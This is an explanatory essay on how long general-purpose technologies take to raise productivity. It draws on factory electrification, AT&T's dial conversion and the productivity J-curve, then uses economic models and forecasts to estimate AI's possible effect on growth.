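Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, traced the change through what engineers and factory managers wrote at the time. In a typical factory of the early 1880s, one steam engine or water wheel turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling of every floor. Leather belts carried power down to the machines. All the shafts turned all day, even if only a few machines were working, and a broken shaft could stop a whole room. Managers had to place machines in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order of the work.

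Manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electric motors in 1883. At first, most just replaced the steam engine with a large motor. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor in the basement turned the shafts for 1,200 looms. The mill could now draw power from a dam upriver, but its shafts, belts and layout stayed the same. In 1891, a large factory could still usually run its machines more cheaply on steam.

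During the 1890s some manufacturers divided their machines into groups and gave each group a short shaft with its own motor, an arrangement called group drive. General Electric's works in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors in about 40 workshops. A manager could stop one group while the others kept running, and could put workshops in separate wings that would have been hard to reach with belts. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%. But fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of production, so even a 25% cut saved less than 1% of total costs.

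The last step was a separate motor for every machine, which engineers called unit drive. It often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because each motor had to meet its own machine's peak demand. But manufacturers could take down the shafts and arrange the machines in the order of the work, so materials no longer travelled back and forth across the building. Overhead cranes could use the space where the shafts had been. The US Government Printing Office fitted 40 more presses into the same building. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised reports from manufacturers whose output had risen by 20 or 30% with the same floor space, machines and workers. Crocker was collecting success stories, so the typical gain was probably smaller.

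| Year | Share of factory machinery driven by electric motors (by power) | Usual arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| 1899 | Under 5% | A motor turning the old shafts, or motors for groups of machines |
| 1909 | 25% | Motors for groups of machines |
| 1919 | 53% | Motors for groups, with unit drive spreading |
| 1929 | 78% | A motor for each machine |

Nobody collected figures on how factories arranged their motors, so Devine inferred the arrangements from textbooks and debates among engineers. Those debates show that the best arrangement was widely known. By 1904 most observers expected unit drive to replace the alternatives for nearly all large tools, but it became the usual method only after the First World War.

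Factories were slow to electrify partly because other industries had to change first. Toolmakers had designed their machines for belts. In 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted 30% of their models to unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor, and a 1928 textbook still described built-in motors as a trend. The electricity supply also had to improve. In 1909 factories generated the power for 64% of their motor capacity themselves, but by 1919 they bought the power for 57% of it from utilities. Few manufacturers, moreover, wanted to scrap a steam plant that still worked. As late as 1962, a shoe factory in Maine was using an electric motor to turn its old line shafts.

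At least one electric utility helped factories figure out how to reorganise, though Narayanan said in *What will be left for us to work on* that this was not the utility's job. In 1905 Detroit Edison announced that it would lend manufacturers motors and do the engineering and installation for free. AI companies are doing something similar when they place engineers with their customers.

### The surge of the 1920s

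Economists often measure productivity as total factor productivity, which is output relative to labour and capital combined. In American manufacturing, it grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929, according to *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999). Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, which suggests a common cause rather than unrelated inventions. In most industries, the capital needed per unit of output also began to fall after rising for decades. Unit drive could explain this, since it let manufacturers produce more in the same building.

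The labour market also changed. Mass immigration from Europe stopped during the First World War, and Congress then restricted it. After 1920, industrial workers' hourly wages were 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Employers became choosier about whom they hired, and fewer workers left their jobs. David and Wright attribute the surge in productivity to the new factories and the new labour market together. Other historians estimate that electrification accounted for between a quarter and a half of the decade's productivity growth in manufacturing.

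### How long the gains were delayed

Census records of individual factories from this period no longer exist, so historians long had to rely on national and industry totals. *Gains from factory electrification* (Damron, 2025) instead uses reports from North Carolina's labour department, which cover 714 cotton mills between 1905 and 1926. The share of mills using electricity rose from 5% to 83% over those years. Mills that switched raised their output per worker by about 10% relative to mills that did not.

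Mills that used only electricity produced about 11% more per worker than mills without it. Mills that combined it with steam or water produced only about 1% more, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This fits the claim that manufacturers gained little by adding motors to an old factory. But it is weaker evidence than the 10% figure because it compares different mills rather than the same mill before and after.

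A gain of 10% is also small compared with the national rise in output per hour. Between 1919 and 1929, the share of factory power that came from electric motors rose by 25 percentage points. If a typical factory gained 10% by switching, this would have raised manufacturing output per hour by about 2.5%, but Devine's figures show a rise of 72%. The rest must have come from new factories, better layouts in factories that already had electricity, or causes that had little to do with electricity. Damron's before-and-after comparison leaves out new mills, where the gains may have been largest, and cotton mills may have had less to gain from a new layout than car plants, for example. Even so, the calculation suggests that electricity alone explains less of the productivity growth of the 1920s than popular accounts imply.

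In *Powering Up Productivity*, Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020) question whether electricity's productivity gains were delayed. They used census data on 156 industries in large urban counties from 1890 to 1940, and compared places within 70 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant with places farther away. Industries that used a lot of power pulled ahead near the plants as early as 1900, as expected if cheap electricity raised productivity quickly. By 1920, being near a plant had raised productivity about 10% more in these industries than in those that used little power. When they ignored location and compared industries nationally, they found the familiar long delay.

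On this evidence, many manufacturers were waiting for affordable electricity rather than struggling to reorganise. Near the hydroelectric plants, industries changed their mix of machinery and occupations within about ten years of electricity's arrival. The data describe industries within counties, so they can't show when a particular factory changed its layout. But they suggest that once a firm can buy the technology at a good price, reorganisation takes less than the forty years usually given for electrification. Anyone with an internet connection can already buy AI, so the wait for access should be much shorter.

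### AT&T's telephone operators

AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone network, took much longer to automate the single task of connecting calls. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) studied why in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*. Early telephone users told an operator whom they wanted to call, and the operator plugged a wire into a switchboard to connect them. In 1889 Almon Strowger invented a machine that did this automatically.

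AT&T introduced its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919. It had converted 32% of its network to dial by 1930 and 60% by 1940. That year, a witness told Congress that the job would be complete in a few years. The company converted its last exchange, on Santa Catalina Island in California, in June 1978.

AT&T was huge, had money, and made its own equipment, so it had the usual means of adopting a technology. It also had a strong motive, because manual switching became harder as the network grew. An exchange with 45,000 subscribers has about a billion possible pairs of callers. By the 1920s AT&T was the country's largest employer, and over half of its workers were operators.

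Besides connecting calls, the operators looked up numbers, helped callers who had trouble, timed the calls and wrote the tickets from which clerks prepared the bills. To replace them, AT&T had to change its telephones, directories, buildings, billing and accounts. It also had to persuade regulators to accept new prices and teach customers to dial. Callers in big cities asked for an exchange by name, but a dial had only digits, so AT&T printed letters beside the digits to let people dial the start of the name.

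Feigenbaum and Gross use a simple model to show why a firm might sensibly leave a good machine unused. Suppose each of the firm's activities, such as billing, combines a task of its own with one task that all activities share, such as connecting calls. The cost of an activity is

$$g = 1 - \frac{\alpha}{2}(\gamma_0 + \gamma_1) - \beta m$$

Here γ₀ is 1 if a machine does the shared task and 0 if people do it, and γ₁ is defined the same way for the activity's own task. The saving from automating both is α. If machines do both tasks or people do both, m is 1 and the firm saves a further β because the tasks fit together. Otherwise m is 0.

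If α is 0.2 and β is 0.15, the activity costs 0.85 when people do everything. Automating only the shared task raises the cost to 0.90, because the firm saves 0.10 but loses 0.15 from the poor fit. Automating both tasks lowers the cost to 0.65. The firm therefore has to change everything or nothing, and changing everything requires a large investment. If the machine were good enough to raise α above 0.3, automating the shared task alone would lower the cost.

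The organisational problem explains only some of the 89 years between the invention and the last conversion. AT&T tested automatic equipment in the early 1900s and found it no cheaper or better than operators. The machines needed about another decade to match operators' speed and accuracy, so much of the first 30 years went into improving the equipment. After 1919 AT&T had a template for converting an exchange, and the remaining obstacle was largely cost. Automatic switching saved the most money in big cities, where manual switching was most complicated, and little in small towns, which AT&T converted as the equipment improved or the towns grew.

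Once a town converted, its telephone workforce changed quickly. Feigenbaum and Gross searched old newspapers for conversion dates and matched them with census records. In cities of up to 100,000 people, a conversion cut the number of operators by nearly half. The telephone companies hired more clerks and mechanics, and replaced some electricians with electrical engineers.

### The productivity J-curve

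Reorganisation can also make productivity look worse than it is, as *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) explains. A general-purpose technology needs complementary investment, such as new procedures, training and organised data. Firms put effort into these things, but national statisticians mostly do not count the results as output, so measured productivity dips while firms are investing. Later it overshoots, because the same investments help to produce goods that statisticians do count. Plotted over time, measured productivity roughly follows the shape of a J.

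Imagine a firm with 100 workers who each produce $100,000 worth of services a year. For two years, ten of them stop serving customers and redesign the firm's procedures around AI. In the fourth year they return to their normal work, and the firm produces $11.5 million. The redesign cost $2 million in lost output. Suppose this investment has to earn 20% a year, or $400,000, to cover depreciation and financing. A full account would treat that $400,000 as an input cost, like the rent on a machine.

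| | Year 1 | Years 2 and 3 (each) | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers serving customers | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| Services sold | $10.0 million | $9.0 million | $11.5 million |
| Value of new procedures created | 0 | $1.0 million | 0 |
| Yearly cost of using those procedures | 0 | 0 | $0.4 million |
| Measured productivity per worker | $100,000 | $90,000 | $115,000 |
| True productivity per worker | $100,000 | $100,000 | $111,000 |

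In the official figures, productivity falls by 10% and then jumps by 28%. In fact it never fell, and it rose by 11%.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the idea to American data on research, software and computer hardware. They found a large J-curve for software, which was still under way, and a smaller one for hardware. By their estimate, total factor productivity was 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017, so the gap widened by roughly 0.3 percentage points a year. That is a noticeable correction to the official growth rate, but it is too small to explain most of the slowdown in American productivity growth after 2004. It also depends on estimates of how much hidden investment accompanied each dollar of software, and few firms record that investment.

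The J-curve is a weak argument for optimism about AI when nobody has measured the hidden investment. Measured productivity dips at first whether a firm is building something valuable or wasting its money, and only the firm building something valuable sees the later rise. In 2018 Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that AI's effect on measured productivity was small but growing.

### AI in American factories

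The best direct evidence on AI and reorganisation comes from manufacturing. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a compulsory Census Bureau survey of about 28,500 plants, of which 22.8% used AI in 2021. This was before ChatGPT, so the AI was mostly software that makes predictions or inspects products. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) combines the Census surveys for 2017 and 2021 with business records for tens of thousands of manufacturers.

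Plants that used more AI were less productive at first. An increase in AI use of one standard deviation, roughly the typical distance between a plant and the average, was associated with 1.33% lower total factor productivity. This could mean that struggling plants turned to AI. To separate cause from effect, McElheran and colleagues used differences in whether a lack of AI skills had held a plant back, and the estimated loss grew to about 44%. That estimate applies only to plants whose use of AI depended on those skills, and they warn against extending it to well-prepared firms. A loss that large would close many factories, so the direction of the result is more believable than its size.

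These losses differ from the dip in the J-curve example, where the firm was really as productive as ever. The plants held larger stocks of unfinished goods, bought robots and cut jobs, which suggests real disruption. At older plants, about half of the loss came from abandoning management practices that had worked well, such as lean manufacturing, which keeps stocks low and relies on workers to deal with problems as they arise.

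Early users of AI did better later. Greater AI use was associated with employment growth of 0.8% over four years in which manufacturing employment fell by 1.5%. Among younger plants, an increase of one standard deviation in AI use was associated with about 2% more growth in output per worker between 2017 and 2021. These figures cover only plants that survived, so they leave out the worst failures. The records also don't show when each plant started using AI or when its gains overtook its losses.

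If the pattern holds for newer AI, the costly part of reorganising will last years rather than decades. McElheran told MIT Sloan that "AI isn't plug-and-play" and that established firms face the most friction. A factory that installs a system to predict demand has to change what people do with the predictions. But an agent that can act on the predictions itself may require fewer changes.

### Whether AI needs the same reorganisation

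Narayanan thinks AI will require at least as much reorganisation as electricity did. In his keynote he compared AI agents that companies advertise as "drop-in replacements" for workers with the electric motors that manufacturers substituted for steam engines. Those manufacturers were disappointed, and he expects firms that replace an employee with an agent and change nothing else to be disappointed too. He thinks the larger gains will come from jobs that consist of directing and controlling AI, as a crane driver controls a machine that does the lifting. He says that change has barely begun, even in software.

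Not every important technology needs a reorganisation, however. Steam engines turned the same shafts as water wheels, and manufacturers adopted them without redesigning their factories. Feigenbaum and Gross point out that doctors took up vaccines and antibiotics quickly without changing medical practice much, and that farmers could plant hybrid corn with hardly any change to their methods.

A drop-in replacement might work better for AI than it did for motors because an agent saves labour, whereas a new motor saved fuel, which was at most about 3% of costs. In a firm that spends 60% of its budget on wages, an agent that took over a quarter of the work at a tenth of the price would cut total costs by 13.5%. The firm could make this saving without reorganising first, though it might gain more if it did reorganise.

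Strowger's machine could only connect calls, so AT&T had to find other ways to do the rest of the operator's work. A machine that could do the whole job, including understanding speech, looking up numbers and writing the billing tickets, would have needed no dials, no letters on the telephone and no lessons for customers. But it would still have had to work at a switchboard, and in large cities the switchboard was the bottleneck. A drop-in replacement is easier to introduce than a partial one, but it keeps the limits of the old arrangement.

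The argument depends on an AI agent that can take over a role, which none of the models in Epoch AI's latest test could do. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, tried this early, announcing in February 2024 that an AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive said that cutting costs had lowered service quality, and Klarna began recruiting people again, while the assistant continued to answer many enquiries. One would expect this if AI can do most of a job but the rest still matters to customers. Klarna used the models of 2024, which were far weaker than today's.

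In software, the evidence on reorganisation is mixed. Agents have increased the amount of code that developers produce far more than the number of releases, which suggests that most teams have sped up one step and left the others alone. Anthropic has gone further and spent five months replacing its overloaded system for combining code, the same kind of change as factories taking down their line shafts. But Anthropic knows the technology unusually well and had few old systems to protect, so most companies will probably take longer to reorganise.

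### Firms built around AI from the start

New firms could adopt electricity more easily because they had no line shafts to take down. In North Carolina, most new cotton mills chose electricity before most existing mills did. Damron found that only 19 of the 136 mills that opened after 1919 did not have it. Three of those 19 had owners who had bought an old factory, and five were in towns where no other mill had electricity. Massachusetts, where the industry was older, also lagged behind North Carolina. By 1929 purchased electricity supplied 41% of the power in its cotton mills, compared with 77% in North Carolina's.

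McElheran and colleagues found the same pattern with AI. Young firms lost less than old ones, and start-ups that aimed for growth did particularly well. Some recent software companies have also grown very fast with few staff. Lovable, a Swedish company whose product builds websites and programs from written descriptions, reported in July 2025, eight months after launch, that its revenue had reached an annual rate of $100 million. It had about 45 employees, so that was over $2 million each. This figure overstates their productivity, because part of the revenue goes to the companies that supply Lovable's models. Lovable also sells AI tools, so its growth doesn't show that a small new firm could displace an insurer or a hospital.

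How much new firms matter depends on how fast they take customers from old ones. Suppose firms built around AI have 1% of an industry's sales. If the ratio of their sales to those of established firms grows by 30% a year, they will take about 17.5 years to reach half of the market. If it doubles every year, they will take less than seven. New software companies sometimes double their sales for several years running. But a new insurer needs a licence, enough capital to pay claims, and customers who trust it to pay them. Most of these would take just as long to get even if AI did all of the insurer's work.

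## From automated tasks to economic growth

An insurer that uses AI to halve the cost of settling small claims has transformed one department, but small claims are a tiny part of the economy. To estimate how much AI could raise a country's output, economists have to combine the savings on every kind of work it affects.

### The share of the economy times the saving

Many estimates start from a result known as Hulten's theorem. When some tasks become cheaper, total factor productivity rises by approximately

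$$\text{gain} \approx \text{share of the economy's costs affected} \times \text{average cost saving}$$

If AI takes on tasks that make up 10% of all costs and makes them 20% cheaper, the economy can produce about 2% more with the same workers and equipment.

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the economist Daron Acemoglu used this rule to estimate that AI would raise total factor productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year. His main inputs, given in Price of Thinking's *Productivity growth*, are that about a fifth of American work tasks are exposed to AI and that firms could soon automate only about a quarter of those at a profit. That leaves about 5% of tasks, so a gain of 0.66% implies an average saving of about 13% on each.

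Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put different numbers into the same formula that year and got 0.7 percentage points a year, about ten times Acemoglu's estimate (Jones and Tonetti 2026, *Past Automation and Future A.I*). MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* traces the gap between the two estimates to their inputs. Acemoglu's share of tasks is the easiest input to challenge now, because he chose it before agents could do a day's programming. But it was a forecast of what firms would find profitable to automate within ten years, and only two of those years have passed.

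The rule also counts only savings on work that people already do, so it leaves out new products and faster research. This omission is one reason Acemoglu's result is so far below those of many other academic economists, a gap that *Contra Acemoglu on AI* tries to explain. The rule is also an approximation that works best for small savings. When a task becomes very cheap, the gain depends on how much the tasks that have not improved limit the rest of the economy.

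### Weak links

Economists use the term "weak link" for a task that is hard to speed up and limits everything that depends on it. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) gives the example of computers that invert matrices very quickly while people still have to decide which matrix to invert. Productivity has grown far less than computing power, which has increased about 100 million-fold according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a summary of a later version of the paper.

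The usual way to write this down is a production function with a constant elasticity of substitution:

$$Y = \left(\sum_i \alpha_i\, y_i^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Here Y is total output, y is the amount of each task done, and α is the task's weight. The elasticity σ, which was about 5.5 for tractors and horses, measures how easily one task can replace another. When σ is below one, the tasks complement each other, and no amount of one can replace the others.

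Suppose that housing requires two equally weighted tasks, designing and building, and that σ is one half. The formula then simplifies to

$$Y = \frac{2}{\frac{1}{y_1} + \frac{1}{y_2}}$$

At first, half of the workers do each task, both amounts are 1, and output is 1. If AI can produce unlimited designs, y₁ becomes infinite and 1/y₁ falls to zero, so output rises to 2, the most it can reach while y₂ stays at 1. If the designers, who now have nothing to do, all become as good at building as the existing builders, y₂ doubles and output rises to 4.

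The same reasoning works for any share of the economy. If tasks that account for a share s of costs become free, output grows by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}} \text{ if workers stay put,} \qquad \left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\sigma}} \text{ if they move}$$

The second version treats labour as the only cost. If σ is zero, meaning that every project needs tasks in fixed proportions, this version becomes 1/(1 − s), which is the most that instant coding could speed up a software team.

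| Share of the economy that becomes free | σ = 0.5, workers stay | σ = 0.5, workers move | σ = 0.3, workers stay | σ = 0.3, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 times | 1.04 times | 1.01 times | 1.03 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times | 1.3 times | 2.7 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times | 2.7 times | 27 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times | 7 times | 720 times |

Most of the gain in output comes from automating the last tasks. If σ is one half and workers do not move between tasks, automating the first half of the economy doubles output, while going from 90% to 99% automation multiplies it by ten.

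The results are very sensitive to σ, whose value is uncertain. Jones and Tonetti consider what would happen if AI did all cognitive work for free, assuming this work makes up a third of the economy. With their preferred σ of 0.3, output would rise by a little under 20%. With 0.5 it would rise by 50%, and with 0.75 by 238%. If σ were one or more, the gain would have no limit. Published estimates of σ fall on both sides of one. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the disagreement between AI researchers and economists to how seriously each group takes weak links.

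Jones and Tonetti also assume that the displaced workers stay idle. In their example, cognitive workers earn as much in total as all other workers. If the cognitive workers moved into the other jobs and doubled the labour there, with no extra machines, the same formula with σ at 0.3 would give a gain of about 48%. Retraining that many people would take years, so the lower figure is closer to the immediate effect, and 48% is closer to what might follow.

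### Slow gains first, large ones later

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti of Stanford based their projections on a study of past automation. A firm automates a task when a machine becomes as cheap as a worker, so the switch saves almost nothing at first. The gain comes later, as the machine improves. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than people's. If American businesses had automated no more tasks after 1950, the country would have lost 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023.

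The paper used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate how much firms had automated each year, a step it calls "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum lead of machines over people in private business falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

The projections add a feedback loop in which automation leads to more ideas, which lead to more automation. In one version, machines keep improving at the rate seen across American business. Growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than if growth had stayed at 2%. In the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, and growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. If machines can eventually do every task, income in the model becomes infinite shortly before 2060. In practice, something the model leaves out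 would have to limit growth before then.

The fast version starts from growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the actual rate, so it doesn't describe the present economy, but it is useful for showing what would happen if the rest of the economy began to behave like the computer industry. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that even this version is too slow. The blog expects growth of at least 30% by 2040 because it expects automation to happen sooner than Jones is willing to consider.

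Jones and Tonetti also consider a future in which 3% of tasks always need people. Growth then speeds up for a long time but eventually falls towards 0.5% a year, the rate at which they assume people get better at their work. In the slower version, this future and the one that ends in explosive growth look identical for about 75 years. Ordinary growth figures in the 2030s would therefore be weak evidence of which future the economy was heading for.

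### Forecasts for the next few years

Official forecasters expect little change. The Congressional Budget Office and the Federal Reserve both project American growth of under 2% a year for the next decade, and the investment bank Goldman Sachs expects just over 2%, according to Faster, Please!'s *AI's phony war?*

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, expect considerably more. The two economists call themselves "extremely bullish on AI" and think an explosion in capabilities has already begun. But they consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and think 4 to 5% is a more reasonable baseline for advanced economies. They were responding to people such as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has said AI could push growth to 10 to 15% a year.

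Growth of 4 to 5% is modest compared with such predictions, but it would be fast for the American economy, which grew by 4.7% in 1999, its best year of the dot-com boom. If it grew by 4.5% a year for 15 years, it would almost double, and would be about 44% larger than with growth of 2%. Cowen's slow take-off would add only about 16% after thirty years. So people who agree that double-digit growth is unlikely can still disagree widely about how much AI will change the economy.

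*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, offers three scenarios for the United States in 2030 instead of a single forecast. Its model, with σ at 0.5, also includes the weak links that Jones wrote about with Tonetti.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work within AI's reach | 20% | 30% | 50% |
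| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI's work done without a person | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth in the year to January 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The share-times-saving rule shows where the difference comes from. Wages make up 60% of income, so in the substantial scenario the gain in total factor productivity is roughly

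$$0.6 \times 0.30 \times 0.40 \times 0.45 = 0.032$$

or about 3%. The last number is the productivity gain expressed as a logarithm. The same sum gives 0.7% for the modest scenario and 14% for the extreme one, a twentyfold difference. The gain on each task accounts for a factor of 2.7, and the amount of work done with AI for a factor of 7.5. The scenarios therefore differ mainly in how much of the country's work people and firms hand to AI by 2030.

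Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026, 14% of work was within AI's reach and AI was used for a tenth of that, or 1.4% of all work. By the same rule, this would have raised productivity by about 0.3%, too little to stand out in national statistics. To reach the extreme scenario, the share of work done with AI would have to grow about twentyfold in three and a half years.

Korinek and colleagues model the diffusion of AI with the same S-shaped curve that Griliches used for hybrid corn, which makes the speeds comparable. AI would take about 19 years to go from 10% to 90% of the work within its reach in the modest scenario, about nine in the substantial one, and about six in the extreme one, which is not much longer than Iowa's farmers took to switch to hybrid seed. Korinek and colleagues assumed these speeds and attach no probabilities to them, so their scenarios show how much depends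 on whether AI spreads over years or decades, but not which is more likely.

Weak links also affect wages in the extreme scenario. Pay in cognitive jobs ends up 11.5% lower than without AI, while pay for all other workers, from nursing assistants to electricians, is 34% higher because their work has become scarce relative to cognitive work. Many displaced office workers can't easily take those jobs, so 18% of cognitive workers are unemployed.

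One year of 15% growth also doesn't mean that growth will stay at 15%. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, compare AI with the light bulb, which raised growth only while people were still installing it. Output stayed higher afterwards, but growth returned to normal. They contrast this with technologies that raise growth for longer, and consider AI's effect on innovation the crucial open question. In the Anthropic Institute's model, faster research adds very little by 2030, even in the extreme scenario. Korinek and colleagues regard that as a lower bound, because they left out some of the ways research could speed up automation. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a plain-language guide to the scenarios, says that self-improving AI would probably drive the extreme scenario.

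### The time needed to build physical capital

In the extreme scenario, GDP rises by 32% although productivity rises by only 13%. Most of the remaining growth comes from extra capital. An automated task needs chips, buildings and electricity instead of a person, so firms want much more equipment. By 2030 the country has 56% more capital than it would have had without AI.

In the model, the capital stock is worth 3.5 times a year's output, so 56% more capital equals almost two years of the country's normal output. The country would have to add nearly all of it between mid-2026 and the start of 2030. This would take extra investment of roughly half of GDP every year, when total investment is normally about a quarter and most of that replaces things that wear out. Foreigners could pay for some of it. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that they assume more capital than five years of saving at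 historical rates would provide. They argue that this is reasonable because automated office work mostly needs computing equipment, which investors around the world finance and builders can install in a year or two.

Present plans are large but far below that scale. The IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026) cites estimates that data centres worldwide may need $6.7 trillion of investment by 2030, while two years of American output is about $60 trillion. The extreme scenario therefore requires a building boom several times larger than the current one. This is a stronger reason to doubt the scenario's date than anything about the models.

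Electricity may be the slowest part to expand. The IMF warns that energy bottlenecks could delay the diffusion of AI. Knowledge Problem's *Booming AI Demand Collides With the Grid* explains that AI companies plan around product development, while power companies must follow the slower timetable of infrastructure and regulation. A power shortage would affect some uses more than others. A law firm can pay more for the little computing it needs, but a business that wants to run millions of agents all day may have to wait for a new power station.

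### What people want the new capacity for

Producing more helps little unless people want the extra output. The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026), an opinion piece from Oxford, estimates that if AI doubled productivity in manufacturing, law and banking, which make up about a fifth of the American and British economies, total output would rise by "only 20 percent". This assumes people would buy twice as many goods, contracts and bank services. If σ is one half and the workers no longer needed move to other industries, the gain is about 13%.

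In *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026), the Cambridge economist Diane Coyle criticises most economic studies of AI for considering only how much more it will let people produce, and not what they will want it for. In the mid-nineteenth century, people had to work about three hours to buy an hour of good reading light. By the late twentieth, they had to work less than half a second. Yet electricity generation is now only about 2% of British GDP, and printing, which once put scribes out of work, is 0.5%. Coyle argues that once a problem is solved cheaply, it stops driving growth, which then depends on problems that people still have and would pay to solve. She expects AI's share of the economy to shrink in the same way, and more of the value to come from human relationships and trust.

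The history is right, but a small share of GDP doesn't mean a small effect. Farming shrank as a share of the economy because farmers became so productive that most could leave and make other things. The formula for weak links predicts the same for AI, since spending shifts towards whatever stays scarce. Coyle's argument is stronger as a reason to expect delay. Someone has to discover what people would like instead of more contracts and software, then build a business that supplies it. AI could speed that up if it found treatments for diseases such as dementia, for which demand already exists.

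### If machines can do nearly everything

All of these limits on growth depend on people remaining necessary for some of the work. If AI and robots could do every task, including building more AI and robots, the weak links would disappear. Economists describe this possibility with a much simpler equation, in which output depends on capital alone:

$$Y = BK, \qquad \text{growth} = iB - \delta$$

Here K is the stock of machines and other capital, B is how much a unit of capital produces in a year, i is the share of output that people reinvest, and δ is the share of capital that wears out. Today, each extra machine adds less output than the last unless there are also extra workers to run it. In a fully automated economy, machines would do that work too, so growth could continue for as long as there was room and material for more of them. Trammell and Korinek, in a review of the research, describe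 such machines as capital that can "self-replicate". They describe AI that also produces new knowledge as capital that can "self-improve", which would raise B and speed up growth further.

Full automation would not be enough by itself to produce very rapid growth. Jones and Tonetti's figures for the present economy are a B (annual output per unit of capital) of about 0.4, with 20% of output reinvested and 5% of capital wearing out each year. With those numbers, a fully automated economy would grow by only 3% a year. To double every year while reinvesting two-thirds of its output, it would need a B of about 1.6, four times as high.

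Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues from standard data on American industry that doubling roughly every year is realistic. A higher B is plausible because much of today's capital consists of houses, offices and roads, which don't make machines, whereas Hanson estimates that a typical factory earns back its cost within months. *The AI Industrial Explosion* makes a similar calculation by supposing that free robots and AIs replace every worker, leaving only physical constraints. Other estimates are lower but still far outside historical experience. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025), a collection by the economist Tom Cunningham, includes a study by Korinek and Suh in which full automation within 20 years raises growth to about 18% a year, while wages fall by about 85%.

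Growth might also speed up well before full automation. In Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, a simulation reaches growth of more than 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, which surprised its builders. Jones and Tonetti found that free cognitive work would add less than 20% to output in total, but that exercise held everything else fixed. If people reinvest the proceeds and automation moves quickly, a simulation can produce several years' worth of gains in one year, as in the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, where AI also does 30% of the work.

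Some weak links may survive even if machines can do everything. Jones and Tonetti list work that seems likely to stay with people for decades, such as running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate deal and playing professional sport. A robot might one day manage all three, but parents may still want a human teacher, and few people would pay to watch robots play tennis. The economy would still change a lot despite such preferences. Even if 1% of it could never be automated and nobody changed jobs, making the rest free would raise output at least sevenfold with σ at 0.3.

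## What changes if AI does the deployment work itself

No earlier technology could install itself. Manufacturers had to work out how to lay out an electric factory, AT&T had to teach its customers to dial, and breeders had to develop hybrid corn separately for each locality. AI could do much of this kind of work for its own deployment. An agent might write the code that connects it to an insurer's payment system, learn the insurer's procedures from its files, train the staff, and later help build the model that replaces it. In that case, electricity and computers would be a poor guide to the later stages of AI deployment, and the forecast that AI will take decades to change the economy would lose much of its support.

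The argument for faster deployment is stronger because AI agents can be copied. AT&T took 59 years to convert its telephone exchanges, one town after another. If an agent learned to set up a claims department for one insurer, its developer could have copies working for hundreds of others within days.

### How much of the delay is engineering

Suppose a technology would normally take 30 years to change an industry, and 8 of those years go to engineering. If AI does the engineering ten times faster, that part takes 0.8 years, but the whole process still takes almost 23. The table divides the other 22 years into three stages and adds a case in which AI also helps with two of them. All the numbers are invented.

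| Stage | Without AI's help | AI speeds up engineering only | AI also speeds up learning and reorganising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 8 years | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Learning to use the technology | 6 years | 6 | 2 |
| Reorganising firms | 10 years | 10 | 5 |
| Trials, laws and trust | 6 years | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 30 years | 22.8 | 13.8 |

In the last column, AI makes learning three times as fast and reorganising twice as fast, compared with ten times for engineering. These smaller speedups save nine years, more than the faster engineering saved. Trials, laws and trust then take six years, which is over two-fifths of the total and would remain even if everything else were instant.

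The stages of deployment overlap, so adding up their lengths overstates the total time. If lawmakers need six years to change a rule and engineers would finish their work in four, faster engineering doesn't make deployment happen sooner. But people often discover what they want from a product only after trying several versions, so faster engineering can also shorten the time they take to learn this.

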